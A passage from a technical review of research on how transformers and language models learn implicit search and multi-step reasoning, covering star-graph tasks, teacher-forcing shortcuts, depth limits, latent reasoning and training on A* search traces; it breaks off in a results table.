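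*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) follows the suggestion to use a curriculum. It fine-tunes language models in stages, raising the maximum lookahead by a fixed amount each time. In one version, the number of different labels in the problems also grows from stage to stage, because it too affects difficulty. According to the title, the curriculum helps, but only up to a limit.

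*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a theoretical study, analyses a transformer that learns to search trees of depth one and then trees of depth two. After the first stage, it can be arbitrarily accurate on trees of depth one, but its success falls exponentially on deeper trees. After the second stage, under the assumptions of the proof, it carries out depth-first search on trees of any depth. A plausible reason for the difference is that an agent in a tree of depth one never has to back out of a branch that has branches of its own.

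### Training graphs beyond the network's reach

Ye and colleagues show that training graphs that are too hard for a network's depth can make it less likely to learn to search. Their networks had to decide which pairs of nodes in an undirected graph are connected. The researchers analysed a simplified transformer in which each layer can combine three stretches of path, so its range triples with each layer. With L layers, it can handle every graph whose diameter (the largest distance between any two connected nodes) is at most 3^L.

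This limit is provably exact when the weights are not negative, and trained networks matched it even without that restriction. Two-layer networks were reliable on pairs of nodes up to 9 steps apart and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 steps apart, but both were unreliable beyond those distances.

In the proof, the weights split into two parts. One follows edges from node to node, and the other uses the rule that two nodes with many edges are probably connected. When two connected nodes are too far apart for the first part to link, training strengthens the rule. Training on graphs with separate pieces weakens the rule, because it wrongly connects nodes in different pieces. The outcome depends on how many of the training graphs contain connections beyond the network's range.

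The researchers tested this on the pairs of separate chains that their ordinary transformers had failed to solve. With ten nodes per chain, the longest path is 9 steps, which is within the range of two layers. When the researchers removed every training graph with a diameter above 9, a two-layer network learned to solve the chains.

Making the training graphs too easy also caused problems. For a one-layer network with a limit of 3, a maximum training diameter of 3 worked best overall. A network trained with a maximum of 2 didn't generalise to distance 3, and one trained with a maximum of 4 had difficulty learning the algorithm at all. Including a small share of graphs beyond the limit in training did little harm.

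This suggests that training on long lookaheads favours search only when the lookaheads are within the network's range. That limit probably doesn't explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks failed on larger graphs, since eight layers of full path-merging would cover 128 steps. Those networks had enough layers for the task, but training rarely found weights that solved it.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

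Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a slower procedure in a network that solves a simpler task. They trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes. The network receives the tree's edges, a goal at the end of a branch, and the root, then writes the path from root to goal. It got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

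For each step, the network works backwards from the goal, a method called backward chaining. In the first layer, attention joins the two ends of each edge and copies the goal to the position where the network will write its answer. Each later layer can climb one edge by finding the edge that leads into the current node and replacing that node with its parent. Since the first layer only prepares the information, a six-layer network can climb at most five edges.

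The researchers tested this by swapping activations between trees. If the attention head in layer 3 supplies the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that position. These swaps preserved nearly all the network's performance on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the heads in the last two layers no longer behaved as described.

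For longer paths, the network has two other methods:

- It climbs from several other nodes at the same time and stores the partial paths at tokens it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. The last layers then join these partial paths to the one from the goal. When the researchers replaced the stored paths with those from another tree, predictions hardly changed for distances of up to five edges but changed considerably beyond that.
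- It raises the scores of the current node's children and lowers the scores of nodes at the ends of branches. This rule looks only one step ahead, but it helps the network avoid dead ends when the other methods don't find the full path.

The network therefore combines a multi-step procedure with a heuristic, and relies more on the heuristic when the problem exceeds the network's depth. *Finding backward chaining circuits in transformers*, the researchers' summary of their work, compares the stored partial paths to a hidden scratchpad. The network begins some of these paths before it has read the goal, which may create unneeded work but reduces the number of steps it must do in sequence.

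It is less clear that climbing a tree counts as search. Every node except the root has exactly one parent, so a network that works backwards never has to choose between routes. Ma and Sojoudi object to proofs about trees on similar grounds, since they see little need for real search in trees. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies whether a one-layer transformer can learn the same task by writing out the path from goal to root and then reversing it.

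Brinkmann and colleagues also examined only one network design trained on one kind of tree, so their results don't show which training conditions produced the procedure. A comment below the online summary proposes testing this by training a network on a mix of similar-looking tasks, only some of which need backward chaining, and seeing how many layers it uses for backward chaining.

### What depth makes possible

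Ma and Sojoudi study depth-first search, with the steps written out, on any directed graph, including those with cycles. They prove that one layer is not enough unless it is very large. To continue the search, the network has to find an edge that starts at the current node and read where it leads, but the two ends of the edge are separate tokens. With one layer, the information that attention must deliver to the output can grow with the number of edges, which may be close to N² for N nodes.

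With two layers, the first layer can join the ends of each edge, as in the tree network, and the second can look up the edge it needs. The required product of heads, width and numerical precision then grows only as N log N. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, N log₂ N is about 10,000, while N² is a million. This product is different from the number of parameters or the running time.

The second layer needs two attention heads. One gives a high score to unvisited neighbours of the current node, and the other gives a lower score to the node the search came from. The network therefore moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise backtracks.

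More layers let the network check whether the goal is near before it chooses a neighbour. In the construction with k layers, the first layer records the edges, the second finds which nodes are one step away, and the last chooses the neighbour. Each of the remaining k − 3 layers doubles the range. The move to the neighbour adds one step, which gives a horizon of 1 + 2^(k−3). If no neighbour leads to the goal within that horizon, the network continues with ordinary depth-first search.

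The procedures differ greatly in how far they can reach, in steps:

| Layers | Backward chaining from one position | Ma and Sojoudi's construction | Path-merging, at most | Ye and colleagues' simplified transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 81 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 32 | 729 |
| 8 | 7 | 33 | 128 | 6,561 |

The columns are not a ranking, because the tasks and networks differ and the simplified transformer doubles its width in every layer. They do show that the number of layers alone doesn't determine how far ahead a network can look. The six-layer network trained on balanced graphs handled lookaheads of up to 20, compared with 9 for Ma and Sojoudi's construction, so the construction's horizon is not an upper limit.

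Their proof that the two-layer version can learn depth-first search makes strong assumptions. The first layer is fixed in advance, and training adjusts only where the second layer's two heads attend. Every training example uses the same graph shape, a short chain leading to a hub with several neighbours, with the nodes renumbered at random. The search shown in each example visits the hub's neighbours one after another and returns to the hub after each.

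The weights must also start from a particular symmetric pattern. With a simpler starting pattern and one common convention for the activation function, the head for backing up never becomes active.

Under these assumptions, the training problem reduces to eight numbers, and the network learns to take valid depth-first steps on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. In a simulation with 16 nodes, the error on 64,325 search positions from 300 random graphs fell at the rates the theory predicts. Training on a single graph shape was enough because the network's design treats all nodes alike and already includes most of what depth-first search needs. Training only had to set how strongly the network favours each kind of move, which is much easier than finding a search procedure from random weights.

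## Star graphs and problems of one fixed depth

Saparov and colleagues trained their most successful networks on many lookaheads at once. The networks may have learned a step from the easy graphs that they only had to repeat on the hard ones. Researchers can remove this help by using star graphs, because every training problem can have the same depth.

### One choice and no local cue

A star graph G(k,m) has a source node in the middle and k branches, each a chain of m further nodes. The problem names the last node of one branch as the target, and the answer is the first node of that branch. Here is a G(3,3) with source 7 and target 8:

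```
7 - 2 - 9 - 4
7 - 5 - 1 - 8
7 - 3 - 6 - 0
```

The network receives the source, the target and the nine edges in random order, such as 6–0, 7–5, 2–9, 1–8, 7–3, 9–4, 5–1, 7–2, 3–6. One way to find the answer is to start at the target, 8, find the edge that joins it to 1, then find the edge that joins 1 to 5. The answer is 5 because it is next to the source.

A random guess among nodes 2, 5 and 3 is right one time in three, and looking only at the edges near the source doesn't improve those odds. Each of the three nodes has one edge to the source and one leading away from it, all branches are equally long, and the nodes are numbered at random. Swapping nodes 8 and 4 changes the answer from 5 to 2 without changing any edge within two steps of the source.

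With m = 2, the answer would be the target's only neighbour, so a single lookup would find it. Depth three is the smallest depth at which one lookup must use the result of another.

### The shortcut in full-path training

Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced this task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) to test whether ordinary language-model training can teach planning. Their networks had to write out the whole path from source to target. They trained on 200,000 graphs of one fixed size and tested on new graphs of the same size. Their path lengths include the source, so their shortest branches have m = 4 in the notation used here. The table gives the percentage of correct paths at that depth:

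| Network | 2 branches | 5 branches | 10 branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 49.8 | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-2 Large, pretrained on text | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| Mamba, a recurrent design | 48.5 | 20.2 | 9.3 |

The networks fitted these training graphs well but did no better than guessing on new ones. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level result on star graphs of varying sizes.

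The explanation is a standard training method called teacher forcing. When a network learns to predict one token of an answer, its input includes all the correct earlier tokens. In the graph above, the full answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. To predict 1, the network is given the previous node, 5, and only has to find the other edge at 5. It can predict 8 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer. When they gave trained networks a random first node, the networks nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

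Only the first node, 5, requires planning. GPT-2 Large failed to learn it even when training left out the rest of the path, which removed the shortcut. It scored 50.2% with two branches and 18.9% with five, about what guessing would give. The shortcut therefore hinders learning indirectly, by letting the network predict the later nodes without learning the intermediate steps that those labels could have taught it. The only label left is the first node, and training on it rewards the network only if every step is right.

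If each step could use any of C operations and only one is correct, a chain of s steps has Cˢ possible procedures, and a nearly correct one gives no training signal. With ten operations, adding a fourth step raises the number of procedures from 1,000 to 10,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that this estimate is too pessimistic if the network tends to reuse the same operation at every step, which is all a star graph needs.

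Two changes to training support their account. When the networks had to write the path backwards from the target, almost all succeeded, because every node then follows from the previous one by a single lookup. The other change, teacherless training, replaced the earlier answer nodes in the input with placeholders, so the network had to work out all the nodes from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large then solved at least 97.8% of graphs with two, five or ten branches of four nodes, and it learned the nodes nearest the target first. The small transformer learned only the two-branch graphs, and Mamba learned none.

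### Changing the presentation or the supervision

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure with 11 seeds and then varied how the problem was written. When the edges of each branch stayed together and in order, and the source and target came before the graph, the network solved graphs with up to five branches with every seed. This isn't evidence of search, because the first node of the target's branch is then always the same number of positions before the target in the text, and the network can find it by counting.

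Ordinary language models still failed when the edges were shuffled. Each position in these models can attend only to earlier positions, so the network must use different rules depending on whether the next edge it needs comes earlier or later in the list. A transformer without this restriction solved the task in nearly all runs if it was large enough and was trained on each graph with more than one target.

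A few months later, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got ordinary language models to learn the task. These networks saw 100 million newly generated graphs, so a lack of examples was not the problem. With the standard task, they still failed on two branches of four nodes. Each of the following changes made at least some small graphs learnable:

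- hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer nodes in the input
- training the network to rank the nodes still to come on the path
- training on branching trees and testing on star graphs
- letting the target be any node on the branch instead of only the last
- mixing graphs with branches of different lengths

The last two changes leave the shortcut fully available but add easier versions of the same problem, in which the target is closer to the source. Frydenlund concludes that networks need subproblems that share steps with the full problem, and that blocking the shortcut is unnecessary. None of the changes kept working as the branches became longer or more numerous. They were also sensitive to the set-up. With a fixed training set and the other original settings, varying the target worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

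Frydenlund also questions whether the difficulty has much to do with planning. In one experiment, the network had to start by listing the first and last node of each branch in pairs. It learned to identify the nodes at both ends but usually couldn't match them, even though following a branch from one end to the other involves no choice. As in Brinkmann and colleagues' trees, a network that works backwards never has to choose. Solving a star graph therefore shows that it can chain lookups, but not that it can compare alternatives.

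Another way to change the supervision is to make the network predict several future tokens at once. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, using star graphs with two branches of four nodes. Ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy however many examples they used, while predicting one extra token gave 100% with 500,000 examples. The trained network still wrote one token at a time, so the extra prediction affected only what it learned.

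Huang and colleagues explain the difference with a proof for a two-layer transformer and branches of two nodes. The extra output has to predict the token after next, which is the target. Its training signal reaches the first layer separately and makes that layer attend to the target. The second layer can then look up the node before the target. The answer needs only one lookup at this size, so the proof doesn't cover longer chains, but the researchers saw the same attention pattern in an eight-layer network trained on five branches of four nodes.

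They also trained networks on binary trees, where every step involves a choice and the shortcut no longer works. Ordinary training made some progress on these trees, but predicting extra tokens was still better in most settings. On other tasks, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% on a logic task called 3-SAT when the network predicted seven tokens at once, but only from 60% to 65% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

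Predicting several tokens at once doesn't always solve star graphs. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), two methods that predict four tokens at once failed on the hardest star graphs, while training the network to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear gave perfect accuracy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports strong results from little data when a network also learns to predict its own next internal state.

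Diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over several rounds and in any order, can also avoid the problem. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), ordinary models stayed near 20% accuracy on graphs with five branches. Several diffusion models came close to 100%, but their training was unstable. One successful run filled in the path backwards from the target, while a failed run of the same design started from the source and guessed.

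### Training on one depth at a time

These methods help the network with labels for intermediate nodes, easier problems or a different design. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested how far networks get without this help. Their networks are supervised only on the final answer, which is the first node, and output it in a single forward pass. Each network trains on graphs that all have the same depth and number of branches.

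The researchers trained a separate copy of each network for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, starting at depth three. If any of the five copies learned the task, they moved one level deeper and started again from the original weights. To compare results across different numbers of branches, they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Guessing scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two branches but 0.67 with ten.

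A depth counts as solved if, for at least one number of branches, guessing would have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing as well as the network. Larger tests require less skill to meet this threshold. With two branches, a network needs 72 right answers on a test of 100 problems, a skill of 0.44, but only about 55% accuracy on a test of 2,048.

Xu and colleagues began with a transformer of eight layers, one attention head and 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs per setting. Its skill was 1.00 at depth three with two to five branches, and between −0.07 and 0.03 at depth four. The success at depth three is consistent with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan found, though Xu and colleagues present it as contrary. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested nothing shallower than depth four and had expected short paths to be learnable.

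A larger network didn't help. The researchers tried 16 and 32 layers, two to eight heads, and widths of 256 and 512 instead of 128, changing one at a time. Every version failed at depth four, and some got worse at depth three. With eight heads, for example, the network no longer learned the five-branch graphs.

This is evidence against Ma and Sojoudi's suggestion that the number of layers explains the limited horizons that experiments have found in transformers. Their construction reaches 33 steps with eight layers, but this network failed at four steps with either eight or 32 layers, so the limit must come from training.

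### How far the language models got

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned language models in the same way. They used Alibaba's Qwen models, which have public weights and 7 to 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also tested GPT-5.4, but could only prompt it, with its hidden reasoning switched off, because OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for that model.

| Model | Training graphs per setting | Deepest level solved | Numbers of branches solved at that depth |
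|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | All five |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | All five |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |
| GPT-5.4, instructions only | None | 5 | – |
| GPT-5.4, three examples in the prompt | None | 7 | – |

Larger models handled many branches much better. The small transformer never learned graphs with ten branches, while every language model solved them at depth three. Larger models improved far less on depth. Qwen 2.5-7B has thousands of times as many parameters as the small transformer but reached the same depth. Graph size can't explain this, since GPT-4o solved a graph with ten branches at depth three, which has 31 nodes, but failed on one with two branches at depth six, which has only 13.

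The results at depth five are erratic. Qwen 3-32B had a skill of 0.99 with four and five branches but about zero with two, three and ten. GPT-4o solved every number of branches except four. No property of the problem would produce this pattern, so it is probably due in part to chance in the individual training runs, and the paper gives only one score per setting. Qwen succeeded in two of five settings at depth five. If each of its runs at depth six also had a 40% chance of success, all five would fail about 8% of the time. A lower chance of success would be even easier to miss. Training with several seeds per setting would show whether the models can't learn depth six or just rarely do.

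### Two stages of training

The networks first learned to name some neighbour of the source, which raised accuracy to 1/k. Accuracy then either stayed there or, after a plateau, jumped to almost 100%. When it stayed there, the small transformer memorised its training graphs, so its error on them kept falling while its error on new graphs rose.

The small transformer failed in different ways depending on what made the problem hard. With ten branches, it didn't finish the first stage, and its accuracy at depth three was about 6%. At depth four with fewer branches, it finished the first stage but not the second. The language models failed only in the second stage.

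To see what the small transformer had learned, Xu and colleagues measured the share of its attention to edges that went to those between the source and target. Equal attention to all k branches would give a share of 1/k. The share was close to 1/k whenever the network failed and well above that when it succeeded with three or more branches. In the successful networks, early layers attended to the target and later layers to nodes progressively closer to the source. With two branches, the share was about one half even for the network that succeeded, possibly because it could check one branch and infer the other by elimination.

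This fits a procedure that traces the path back from the target. But the researchers measured attention only at the final position and did not change any activations to test whether the answer depended on this pattern. Their evidence is therefore weaker than that from the activation swaps Brinkmann and colleagues used to show backward chaining in their tree network.

### Going deeper than the training problems

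Xu and colleagues took each language model, trained on the hardest setting it had solved, and tested it at depths from three to ten. All the models were nearly perfect up to their training depth, and all except Qwen 2.5-7B did better than chance beyond it. Qwen 3-32B, trained only at depth five, stayed above chance up to depth eight.

GPT-4o's limit is less certain. According to the paper's text, it is four steps beyond the training depth of five, or nine, but the abstract and summary chart give eight as the maximum for any model. Eight is the safer figure. Performance also fell steadily with distance, so these models did not solve depth eight reliably.

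Models trained directly on deeper problems did worse. According to the paper, those trained at depths six, seven and eight never did better than guessing, though its results table stops at depth six. A model can therefore carry out more steps in one forward pass than it can learn to carry out by training directly on problems of that length.

The mistakes on deeper problems hint at the procedure. The researchers sorted wrong answers into wrong neighbours of the source, later nodes on the correct branch, and everything else. (The printed definitions use the number of branches where they seem to need the depth.) For Qwen 2.5-7B, 95% of the errors were later nodes on the correct branch, so it had evidently worked back from the target and stopped too soon. Models that never got past the first stage of training didn't make this kind of error.

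Qwen 2.5-7B, which trained only at depth three, may have learned only to take two steps back from the target. That rule is always right at depth three, but at any greater depth it lands on the correct branch too far from the source. The models trained at depth five must have learned something more flexible, because a fixed four steps back would have taken them past the answer at depth three. They seem to use the source's position, as a search that checks its progress would.

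More capable models made a smaller share of these errors. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models learn several strategies at once, but did not test this.

### Discovering a procedure and carrying it out

Xu and colleagues use these results to explain why Saparov and colleagues' small networks could look much further ahead. A network needs enough layers and suitable weights to carry out a procedure, and training has to find those weights. Training on a mixture of depths makes this easier, because a network that can already solve problems of depth three only has to repeat the same step once more to solve problems of depth four.

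In the earlier example, each step has ten possible operations. If training rewards only a complete chain of four steps, there are 10,000 procedures to consider. If it also rewards chains of one, two and three steps, the network can learn each step before it needs the next, which leaves 4 × 10 = 40 options. Gradient-based training doesn't try procedures one by one, but the comparison shows why easier problems can matter more than extra layers.

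Saparov and colleagues used graphs that differed from those of Xu and colleagues in more than their mix of depths, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of a curriculum. Frydenlund's experiments are a better test, since the same kind of network failed on star graphs of one length but learned when the lengths varied. However, that curriculum worked only on small graphs, so a mixture of depths doesn't guarantee deep search.

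As a control, Xu and colleagues trained the models to write out the path backwards from the target, one node at a time, until they reached the answer. Every Qwen model learned this within about 20 training updates and had an average skill of at least 0.99, even at depth twenty. The small transformer also solved most settings, though it failed on some with five or ten branches. This shows that the rule is easy to learn when training labels every step. But each written node gives the model another forward pass and a record of its position, so the result doesn't show that the models could carry out twenty steps internally.

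A further experiment comes closer to separating whether training can find a procedure from whether the network can carry it out. The researchers first trained the small transformer to write the whole path back, then removed the written nodes one by one, beginning with the first, until only the answer remained. With two branches, the network then solved depth six in a single forward pass, although direct training had failed at depth four. The same architecture can therefore carry out a deeper procedure than direct training finds. With three or more branches, this method also failed from depth four on, so finding the procedure isn't the only obstacle for a network this small.

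"Discovery" describes the language models less exactly. GPT-4o was already above chance at depth four before any fine-tuning, and then needed only 100 graphs to reach depth five. It probably improved a procedure it had partly learned in pretraining. Bachmann and Nagarajan had noted that earlier exposure to related problems could make the first node learnable.

### How firm the ceiling is

The amount of training differed greatly between models. The small transformer received about 49,000 updates per setting. Going by the batch sizes in the paper, the Qwen models received only about 250 to 310, in a single pass through their data, and OpenAI's interface trained GPT-4o for ten passes through its 100 graphs. Xu and colleagues argue that more data is unlikely to help much, because performance drops from near-perfect to guessing when the depth increases by one step. But learning in these experiments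 comes in a sudden jump after a long plateau, so a run that ends before its jump looks the same as one that would never have succeeded.

The case is stronger for the small transformer. Frydenlund's networks trained on 100 million different graphs and still failed at depth four, although their training used the full path instead of only the first node.

GPT-5.4's limit depends partly on how strict the test is. Without examples, it failed to qualify at depth six, but with ten branches it got 25 of 100 answers right and needed 26. Across all five numbers of branches, it got about 207 of 500 right, compared with 138 expected from guessing. It almost certainly had some ability at depth six, so its limit of five steps without examples is too low. Three examples raised its average skill at that depth from 0.19 to 0.63. Every model that the researchers could fine-tune did at least as well after fine-tuning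 as with examples in the prompt, so they treat seven steps as a lower bound on what GPT-5.4 could learn.

All these depths come from one highly symmetric family of graphs. Xu and colleagues chose it because it offers no heuristics, and they acknowledge that problems such as proving theorems or writing code may provide partial cues that make a procedure easier to discover. Frydenlund goes further, arguing that graph search shouldn't stand in for search in general because part of the difficulty may come from reconstructing the graph from shuffled edges.

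## Direct answers, written steps and repeated internal steps

Xu and colleagues' language models could trace a star graph much further back when they wrote down each node than when they had to answer immediately. A network can also run extra forward passes without writing anything, by using its internal state as its next input. Researchers have compared these options by training similar networks that differ mainly in where they can do intermediate work.

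### One network in five versions

Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of a four-layer transformer from scratch, using the same 400,000 problems and the same training budget for each. Each problem lists the edges of a directed graph as sentences of the form "A is B", then names a start node and two candidates. The network has to say which candidate can be reached from the start. Only one can, so a guess is right half the time. The shortest path to the right candidate was 3 to 6 steps long in training and 7 to 12 in the test on longer paths.

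| Version | Between the problem and the answer | Accuracy at 3–6 steps | Accuracy at 7–12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | Lowest, and varies with the seed | Clearly below the latent versions |
| Chain of thought | Writes the shortest path | High, but falls as paths get longer | Lowest |
| Pause tokens | Reads six identical filler tokens | Just below the latent versions | Clearly below the latent versions |
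| Full latent | Takes its last layer's output as its next input, for six thinking positions | Nearly perfect | Second highest |
| Bottleneck latent | Does the same, then answers from those six states alone | Nearly perfect | Highest, by a small margin |

The chain-of-thought version generalised worst, even though it had a label for every step and the latent versions had none for the intermediate steps. One possible reason is that the written path contains no dead ends, so the network has to identify which neighbour of the start leads to the right candidate before it writes the first step, much like naming the first node of a star graph. Another is that longer problems require longer texts than the network wrote in training, whereas the latent versions use six thinking positions for every problem. A chain of thought that recorded the whole search, including failed branches, might do better.

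### The cues behind similar accuracy

All five versions did well within the training range, but they didn't all reach their answers the same way. The graph generator had left a second cue besides the one in the edges of the start's neighbours. The right candidate tended to have fewer incoming edges than the wrong one.

To find out which versions used these cues, Cheng and Zhang built matched pairs of graphs with the same answer. In one set, they redirected one or two spare edges to either the right or the wrong candidate. This strongly affected the accuracy of the direct and pause-token versions, but had much less effect on the latent versions and almost none on the chain-of-thought version. In the other set, they exchanged spare edges between the start's two neighbours, and only the chain-of-thought version was strongly affected. It favoured the neighbour with fewer incoming edges relative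 to outgoing ones, both in its first written step and in its answer. The first test alone would have suggested that the chain-of-thought version didn't rely on surface cues.

The long test graphs have longer paths, but they also lack the cue about the candidates' incoming edges, because their generator builds the right and wrong candidates' parts of the graph in the same way. Some of the drop in accuracy for the direct and pause-token versions may therefore come from the missing cue instead of the longer paths. The matched pairs are better evidence of what these versions learned, because they show that the versions rely on edge counts even when paths are short.

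### Following the search through the latent steps

To see whether the latent versions searched, Cheng and Zhang listed the nodes exactly d steps from the start node in each problem and checked whether problems with similar lists also had similar activations. For larger d, the match was best at later thinking steps, as it would be if the network were searching outward from the start. They found no consistent pattern of this kind for a search backwards from the candidates.

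This is only a correlation, so the researchers also swapped internal states between paired problems. For example, one problem might have the chains R→A→B→C and S→T→U→V, with R as the start and C and V as the candidates. Its pair replaces the edges A→B and T→U with A→U and T→B, so R leads to V instead of C, but every node keeps the same number of edges. The researchers transferred the state from one thinking step at a time and let the network recompute the later steps.

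If each state records how far the search has got, an exchange near the start should affect early states, and one farther away should affect only later states. The bottleneck version showed this pattern clearly, the full latent version less clearly, and the pause-token version not at all. On eight-step problems with the exchange at depth four, replacing a single state made the bottleneck version choose the other problem's answer up to 69.9 percentage points more often.

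Six positions were enough for paths of up to twelve edges, so the search doesn't advance exactly one edge per thinking step. Using five or seven positions instead of six barely changed the bottleneck version's accuracy.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that carry out the search. The bottleneck version has 20 components, with four attention heads and one feed-forward block in each of its four layers. They removed components one at a time, replacing each with its average output, as long as the network's choices stayed nearly the same. Eight components remained. On new problems of 7 to 12 steps, these eight made the same choice as the full network 90.9% of the time. Agreement fell to 52.7% when these eight were removed and to 55.8% when a random eight were kept instead, both close to chance.

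One attention head in the last layer finds edges that begin at nodes the search has reached and retrieves the nodes where those edges end. The layer's feed-forward block helps add the result to the state for the next step. This head and two others compare the state with the candidates.

Like path-merging, this counts as search. But the eight components cover only the repeated steps. The researchers left the network's initial processing of the problem intact, and the activations at the candidates' positions already contained information about the graph. The network may therefore do part of the search during that initial processing.

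### Training on a complete search

Another approach is to train a transformer to write out a whole search, including its dead ends. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, did this with A* on mazes and Sokoban. A* always continues from the position n with the smallest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the number still needed. For mazes, h(n) is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. The written trace lists every position that A* adds to its list of options or removes from it, along with both numbers. One group of transformers learned to write the trace and then the solution, and another learned to write only the solution.

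On mazes, transformers trained on solutions alone got much worse with 100,000 training mazes or fewer, while those that wrote traces stayed fairly accurate. Even the smallest trace-writing transformer, with 15 million parameters, did better than a solution-only one with 175 million. Making the solution-only transformers larger didn't help much when data were scarce. For the trace-writing transformers, size mattered only with the smallest training set, 50,000 mazes. The solution-only transformers also lost accuracy much faster as the mazes grew.

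The transformers that wrote traces reproduced A* very accurately. On over 90% of test mazes, they wrote thousands of tokens without a single error.

The effect was smaller in Sokoban, where the researchers tested on 200 new puzzles:

| Parameters | Training text | Solved (%) | Solved in the fewest moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | Solutions only | 90.3 | 86.8 |
| 45 million | A* traces and solutions | 92.5 | 90.8 |
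| 45 million | Shortened traces and solutions | 95.5 | 93.7 |
| 175 million | Solutions only | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| 175 million | A* traces and solutions | 95.2 | 93.2 |
| 757 million | Solutions only | 96.5 | 92.2 |

At 175 million parameters, traces increased the share of optimal solutions but not the share of puzzles solved. To produce the shortened traces, the researchers sampled 32 outputs per training puzzle from a transformer that had learned to imitate A*. They kept the shortest output that ended in an optimal solution, if it was shorter than the original, and trained the transformer further on the resulting data. After three rounds, the transformer, called Searchformer, wrote traces 26.8% shorter than those of A*. It may have learned to choose better positions to explore or to do some of the exploring internally, but the length of the traces doesn't show which.

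Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison in *Stream of Search (SoS)* using Countdown, a game where the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In an example from *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the numbers are 2, 3 and 5 and the target is 10. A depth-first search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, but it still has to use the 3, which gives 13 or 7. It goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 or 1. It then tries 2 + 3 = 5, which leads to 5 + 5 = 10. A network trained on solutions is shown only the last two calculations, while one trained on searches is also shown the failed attempts.

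Gandhi and colleagues used problems with four numbers to train one 250-million-parameter transformer on written searches and another on 500,000 correct solutions. The searches came from 12 strategies, and only 57% of the searches found a solution. Yet the transformer trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems with new inputs, compared with 25.73% for the one trained on solutions. The transformer trained on searches didn't closely follow any one of the 12 strategies. After further training that rewarded success, the transformers solved 36% of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

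The scoring favours the transformer trained on searches, because a problem counted as solved if the right calculation appeared anywhere in the output. That transformer could try many combinations, while the other wrote a single solution. A fairer test would let the other transformer make as many attempts as fit in the same amount of text.

Changing the training objective can also improve on ordinary solution-only training, without written searches. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) used Lehnert and colleagues' mazes but trained an 8-million-parameter transformer to predict several steps of the solution at once, without traces. It solved 85.5% of 30×30 mazes, while a 15-million-parameter transformer trained to predict one token at a time solved 13.3%. The smaller model also compared well with the transformers that had learned from traces of 100,000 mazes.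 As with star graphs, part of the difficulty seems to come from next-token training.

### Whether the trace has to make sense

If a written search helps because the network follows it, then training on traces from the wrong problems shouldn't help. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 500-million-parameter transformers on 30×30 mazes. Some learned from correct A* traces, while others learned from traces swapped between mazes, with each maze keeping its correct solution. The transformers trained on swapped traces did about as well as the others, and better on mazes from generators that they hadn't trained on. Even those trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path.

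Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions improved the solutions but did not consistently improve the traces. Trace length was also only weakly related to how much computation the maze required. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper that discusses these experiments, suggests that a transformer may benefit from any consistent pattern in the traces, regardless of what the traces mean. Or the extra tokens may help by giving it more forward passes, as pause tokens do.

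Content matters more in a set of generated school-maths problems studied by Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. These problems require a network to pick out the relevant quantities and calculate them in a workable order. This is sequential computation, but it isn't search, because the network can work out each quantity directly from earlier ones without trying alternatives. The researchers trained transformers with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

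| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
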